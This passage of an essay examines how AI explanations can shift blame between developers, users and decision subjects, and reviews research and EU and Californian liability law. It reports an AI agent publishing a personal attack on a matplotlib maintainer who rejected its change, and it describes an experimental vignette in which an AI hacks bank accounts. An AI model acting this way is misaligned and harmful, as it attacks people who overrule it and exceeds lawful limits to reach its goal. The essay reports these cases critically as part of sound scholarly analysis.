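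Lima and colleagues illustrate the shift of responsibility with US employment law. A worker who alleges disparate treatment, meaning that an employer treated her worse because of something like her race or sex, has to prove it. An explanation may seem to equip April to do this, and so leave her the job of finding discrimination even though she neither controls nor understands the software. The example counts less against explanations than it seems to, because April would have to prove discrimination without an explanation too, and one that listed her race would help her a great deal. An explanation would do harm if it listed only her postcode and hobbies, and everyone then took her failure to find discrimination as a sign that there was none.

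There is little evidence about what companies actually do. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Both the papers and the interviewees described developers and others deflecting blame through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices. One interviewee spoke of "accountability washing". Another expected developers to use a defence from aircraft manufacturing, where a company can blame the supplier of a part. These are professionals' accounts and scholars' arguments, and the researchers do not treat the number of mentions as a measure of how common the practice is.

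They also examine an incident in which an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog and not to the maintainer's account of events.

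This is one person's estimate, and an attack is not a post-hoc explanation. But the case is a real example of what Lima and colleagues worry about. Some people who read the machine's account sided with it against the person it had harmed, while the human who had started it stayed out of sight.

### Users in the middle

Lima and colleagues discuss users only briefly in the 2022 paper, suggesting that users may absorb designers' responsibility because they are closer to the harm. They cite Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest a machine can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as part of a car is built to take the force of a crash.

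Explanations could make a crumple zone worse. Suppose Herbert has an hour to review 300 rankings, each with a list of the features behind it. He cannot study them, but the company's records show that he had the explanation for April's ranking in front of him when he approved it. *No One to Blame* uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases like this, in which someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. If Herbert had a day for ten rankings and the power to overrule them, the same explanation would give him real responsibility, as Baum and colleagues want. Shifting responsibility to users is therefore a mistake only if they lack the time, knowledge or authority to act on what they learn.

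Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how judgments of a user change when people hear about the developer. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to hack bank accounts to do it. Participants blamed the AI more than the user (78 versus 45 on a 100-point scale). A later version added a developer that had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants judged the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. They also rated the user as less of a cause than people had in the version without a developer, even though the new story added that the user had left the system unsupervised. Ratings of the AI barely changed.

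In the experiment, people blamed the user less when they learned what the developer had failed to do. The experiment did not involve explanations, but this result suggests that explanations would protect users from blame if they disclosed such failures. A list of the features behind April's ranking contains nothing about skipped tests or badly chosen training data, so it would probably do little to reduce the blame on Herbert.

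### From public blame to legal escape

Courts don't have to share the public's view of who is to blame. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a rejected job applicant to proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies screening software to employers. The ruling does not establish that Workday discriminated, but the company now has to defend itself against the claims even if the public blames the software instead.

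Lima and colleagues reply partly that public attitudes affected the regulation of genetically modified organisms, and that research on self-driving cars suggests unpopular liability rules may slow their adoption. They also warn that a law far removed from ordinary ideas of responsibility may become a "law in the books", unfamiliar to the people whose behaviour it should guide.

The point about legislation is plausible, but the point about adoption is harder to accept when the developer is liable. Someone who blames the machine for a crash has no obvious reason to avoid buying one just because its manufacturer would have to pay. The worry makes more sense if the law holds the owner liable for something the owner considers the machine's fault.

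It is also unclear whether the public blames organizations less when an algorithm does the harm. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that participants did not hold public bodies to a lower standard for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of agency laundering, at least by public bodies. However, participants assigned the public body more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm in-house than when the algorithm came from outside, so a public body might escape some blame by buying its software. In the terms of the 2022 paper, the public body is the user, so this conflicts with the idea of users as crumple zones. The blame may move to the outside developer, where Lima and colleagues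 think much of it belongs, but if nobody receives it, outsourcing creates a responsibility gap of its own.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports earlier, less reassuring results about private companies. People are less likely to find a company legally liable when it discriminates through an algorithm. Perhaps people expect more of governments than of companies, or perhaps they will call an organization responsible but hesitate to find it legally liable. Neither result is about explanations, so neither shows whether an explanation would widen or narrow the difference.

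Lay opinion affects legal outcomes most directly when jurors decide who was at fault. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors raised the victim's share of the fault from 10% to 25%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by that share, the change would have cut the payment for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

Maya is unlikely to get as far as a jury. According to *For Me or Against Me?*, people who receive an unfavourable decision tend to consider it fairer, and to react less negatively, when it comes from an AI system rather than a human. An explanation that tells her how to succeed next time may make her more inclined to accept the refusal, although nobody seems to have tested this. If she takes the $8,000 and never asks about the other $12,000, the bank avoids scrutiny even under a law that would hold it fully liable.

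## The proposed remedies and the law since 2022

An explanation of Maya's refusal would not tell her who chose the points in her bank's model, or why. Lima and colleagues want companies to record such choices as they make them. They borrow a framework called reviewability, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh derived from English administrative law in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). An English court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. The official must consider all relevant information, ignore anything irrelevant and not leave the decision entirely to someone else, but has no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can examine an automated decision in much the same way, mostly without an explanation of the model.

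The framework has four stages. For the software that ranked April, the records might cover:

- Commissioning: why Herbert's employer wanted the software, what its contract with the developer says, and who assessed the risk of discrimination.
- Model building: where the training data came from, which inputs the developer chose or rejected, and which definition of fairness it used in its tests.
- Decision-making: what the software received and produced for April, what Herbert saw, and what he did next.
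- Investigation: who audited the system, what they found, and what the companies changed.

The records have to describe what people actually did, because daily practice often differs from the manual. But Cobbe and colleagues do not want companies to record everything. Irrelevant logs can overwhelm an auditor, and they may expose applicants' private lives.

A court could use such records to question the developer, as Bovens's idea of accountability requires, but only if it can get them. In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues mention, an applicant could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. Herbert's employer would need to secure a right to audit the developer before buying the software. Cobbe and colleagues also accept that transparency is of limited use unless someone has the power to act on it.

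### Whether to explain, and with what model

Lima and colleagues also suggest asking, when a system is commissioned, whether it needs to explain its decisions at all. They take the question from Robbins, who argued that the need for an explanation should depend on the particular decision, not the technology behind it. Hiring systems will usually need to explain their decisions.

An employer can also change what it uses the software for. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against AI that largely replaces decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs. It allows opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as someone can still explain the decision. For example, Herbert's employer could use its software only to flag applications he has rejected and should reread. He could then give his own reasons for every decision. But he would have to read every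 application first, and the employer presumably bought the software to avoid that.

If a system's decisions do have to be explained, Lima and colleagues prefer an interpretable model to post-hoc explanations. They argue that interpretable models draw more attention to the designers' role, because designers have to make the model understandable while they build it. They offer no evidence that the public would notice this. A better reason is that an interpretable model leaves designers less freedom to choose a convenient explanation. If Maya's bank published its table of points, she would see the 12-point penalty for being born abroad, and the bank could not show her only the $8,000 option. An interpretable model would protect her no better than an opaque one if the bank kept the table secret.

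People can also read a model without seeing what is wrong with it. April could read every weight in a simple formula without realizing that her postcode stands in for her race. A published points table would show Maya exactly what she needed to change, so she might seem even more in control than if she had received a single counterfactual. Lima and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but it follows from their argument about decision subjects.

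### Testing explanations on the people who receive them

Where a system needs post-hoc explanations, Lima and colleagues ask designers to test these explanations on users and decision subjects while still building the model. A test could show that people see the software as a rational agent, rely on it too much or overestimate their control over it.

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) examined what developers produce without such tests. They analyzed coursework by 194 graduate students, most of whom had experience in data science or software engineering. The students designed explanations for a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to explain both the device in general and its individual results.

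In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy at random. Some versions were a single sentence and others added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve people's dignity, and some versions gave no purpose. The version students received made little difference to what they wrote. In the second experiment, 70 students from another semester all received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. They complied with more of the requirements, but their explanations were hardly any better. The researchers judged that 88% of all the solutions would probably make no sense to someone without expertise in machine learning. One student explained a diagnosis by printing an array of numbers for the top row of pixels in the image.

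Students in the first experiment rarely named the person or organization responsible for the system, although the policy's first sentence called for this. They also often claimed to have complied with the policy when they clearly had not, which is a bad sign for any law that lets developers assess themselves.

The students had no contact with nurses or patients, and the researchers rated the explanations without showing them to any. The second experiment also specified whom the students should write for, so grading may not account for all of the improvement in compliance. Still, most of the students did not work out what a patient would want to know, even though they knew the technical tools and had written instructions. One of the few who did explained what the scan had found, warned that it could lead to blindness, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Nahar and colleagues,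 like Lima and colleagues, recommend testing explanations on real users, but Nahar and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

### After the software goes into use

Lima and colleagues want everyone's duties to be explicit by the time Herbert's employer starts using the software. Designers should not leave users or decision subjects with responsibilities that belonged to an earlier stage, such as looking for bias. There are exceptions. Designers should not be liable if a user misuses the software in a way the designers could not have foreseen, and decision subjects may abuse explanations to game a system. Cobbe and colleagues have a similar worry about explanations. People often have no real choice about whether a model judges them, so it is unclear why they should have to learn to evaluate it.

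An explanation might be more useful to an auditor than to April. She sees one ranking, but an auditor can compare thousands and may find that the postcode that kept April out also kept out most Black applicants. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh argued similarly in 2025 for using explanations to diagnose injustice.

Diagnosing a fault in an algorithm may require more than an explanation of the model. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that explaining some outputs requires explaining the social structures that shaped them, giving a racially biased healthcare algorithm as an example. Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known case of this kind in 2019. The algorithm estimated patients' needs from their past medical costs. The American health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients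 needed. A list of inputs would have shown that past costs mattered, but not why relying on them was unfair.

Pamuk focuses on governments in *Beyond Transparency*. She argues that counterfactuals and transparency are both meant to empower individuals but create new relationships of dependence, and she proposes explanations that help the public scrutinize those in power. Either approach would spare April the detective work, but both require outsiders to have access to the system, which a developer with something to hide will not volunteer.

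### Disclaimers and responsible machines

Lima and colleagues suggest that the law might require explainable algorithms to declare that they lack agency, intentions and rationality, much as some proposals would require bots to identify themselves. The experiments on blame offer only indirect evidence about whether this would work. Avoiding mental verbs is an easy first step. Participants who brought up the people or programming behind a system tended to blame the developer more, so a disclaimer that names the developer might work better than one that only denies that the machine has a mind. April's rejection could name the company that built the software, describe the hiring records it used for training, and state that her prospective employer chose to rank applicants this way. A bare statement that "the system does not make decisions" could shift the blame onto Herbert.

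The researchers also leave open the more controversial option of holding algorithms responsible in some form. They cite Mark Coeckelbergh's idea that machines could be "virtually" responsible to the extent that they appear to be moral agents. They also cite Bernd Stahl's idea of "quasi-responsibility", which would serve social goals and might make it easier to hold humans responsible later. Others have proposed giving AI systems legal personhood. Lima and colleagues endorse none of these ideas and ask whether they would have any benefit.

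The usual objection is that a machine cannot suffer or be guilty, so punishing it is pointless. A more practical problem is that a machine owns nothing and so cannot compensate anyone. If jurors could assign it part of the fault, the victim would lose that share of the compensation unless somebody else, presumably the developer or the user, had to pay it. The law can make them pay without calling the machine responsible.

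### Blame, compensation and the case for binding law

Lima and colleagues do not trust developers to adopt these remedies voluntarily. Explainability is the most common principle in published guidelines on AI ethics, but nobody can enforce a guideline, and companies can use one for ethics washing. The researchers want the law to set out the duties of designers, users and decision subjects in advance. The law could also make several parties jointly liable if they fail in their duties. If a court held the developer and April's prospective employer jointly liable for $90,000 and the developer went bankrupt, April could collect the whole amount from the employer.

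Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors do not propose a specific legal framework, and they don't always separate whom to blame from who should pay. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that these questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. A court deciding whether April's developer is to blame would want to know what the developer knew about its training data and which tests it skipped. To decide who should compensate April, the court might need to know only that the software caused the harm and which company the law holds liable for it.

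*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that strict liability compensates victims of certain kinds of harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Otherwise, when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can be singled out, the harm looks like bad luck and the victims go uncompensated. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if nobody blames it, so it matters much less if an explanation makes the machine look blameworthy. But strict liability does not give April someone who owns up to what happened, which Baum and colleagues think she is owed.

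### What European law now requires

Lima and colleagues criticized the draft of the European Union's AI Act for not addressing how and when designers would be liable. They also thought it let designers "wash their hands" by assessing themselves against standards that industry could influence. The version the EU adopted in 2024 classifies hiring software and credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. These duties have much in common with reviewability.

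The Act's rules for systems like April's do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their starting date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. A product already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. The developer of April's software may therefore be able to keep selling it unchanged for years.

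The criticism of self-assessment still holds. Of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include hiring, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so a developer of hiring software will assess its own compliance. The law presumes that the developer complies if it follows the official standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), by contrast, criticizes the amendment because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has gained time without fixing this.

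The final Act also includes a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text, which lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the "main elements" of a decision based on its output and the system's role in that decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful. April would ask Herbert's employer, the deployer in her case, and could learn how much the ranking influenced Herbert, which a chart of features would not show. The developer has no duty to her under this article, so it can stay out of sight and leave the explanation to its customer.

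It is not entirely clear whether April can use this right today. The amendment's preamble postpones only three sections of the Act, and none of them contains Article 86, which suggests that the article has applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An employer could therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

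The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, contains an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lima and colleagues noted in 2022 that courts had yet to interpret this right. The EU Court of Justice did so on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but that giving her a complex formula would not.

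The court accepted something very close to a counterfactual, the type of explanation Lima and colleagues most distrusted. But it also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and how. A bank that told Maya only about the $8,000 option, and concealed that it had used her birthplace, would probably fall short. This makes selective explanations riskier for companies. The court also placed the duty to explain on the firm that produced the score, not only on the company that relied on it. If the firm claims trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

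### Who has to pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation, which these rights to an explanation do not. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the developer strictly liable for certain kinds of damage if the product is defective. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes the case too difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI works. Companies that are liable for the same damage can be held jointly liable, as Lima and colleagues suggested.

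This closes much of the gap for someone like Taylor in the hospital story, whose heart attack followed a mistake by triage software. It does not help April, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that would have helped April, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to prove that a company's fault had caused the harm. One of the Commission's examples was discrimination by AI in recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. April can still rely on ordinary discrimination law. In the EU, if she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, her prospective employer has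 to prove that there was none. An honest explanation could supply those facts, but her claim would mainly be against the employer, not the developer.

California has addressed the use of AI as a scapegoat more directly. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out agency laundering as a defence in those cases, even if the public blames the AI. The law does not make anyone newly liable. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, which is the problem Matthias described in 2004, or that someone else was at fault, including the person harmed.
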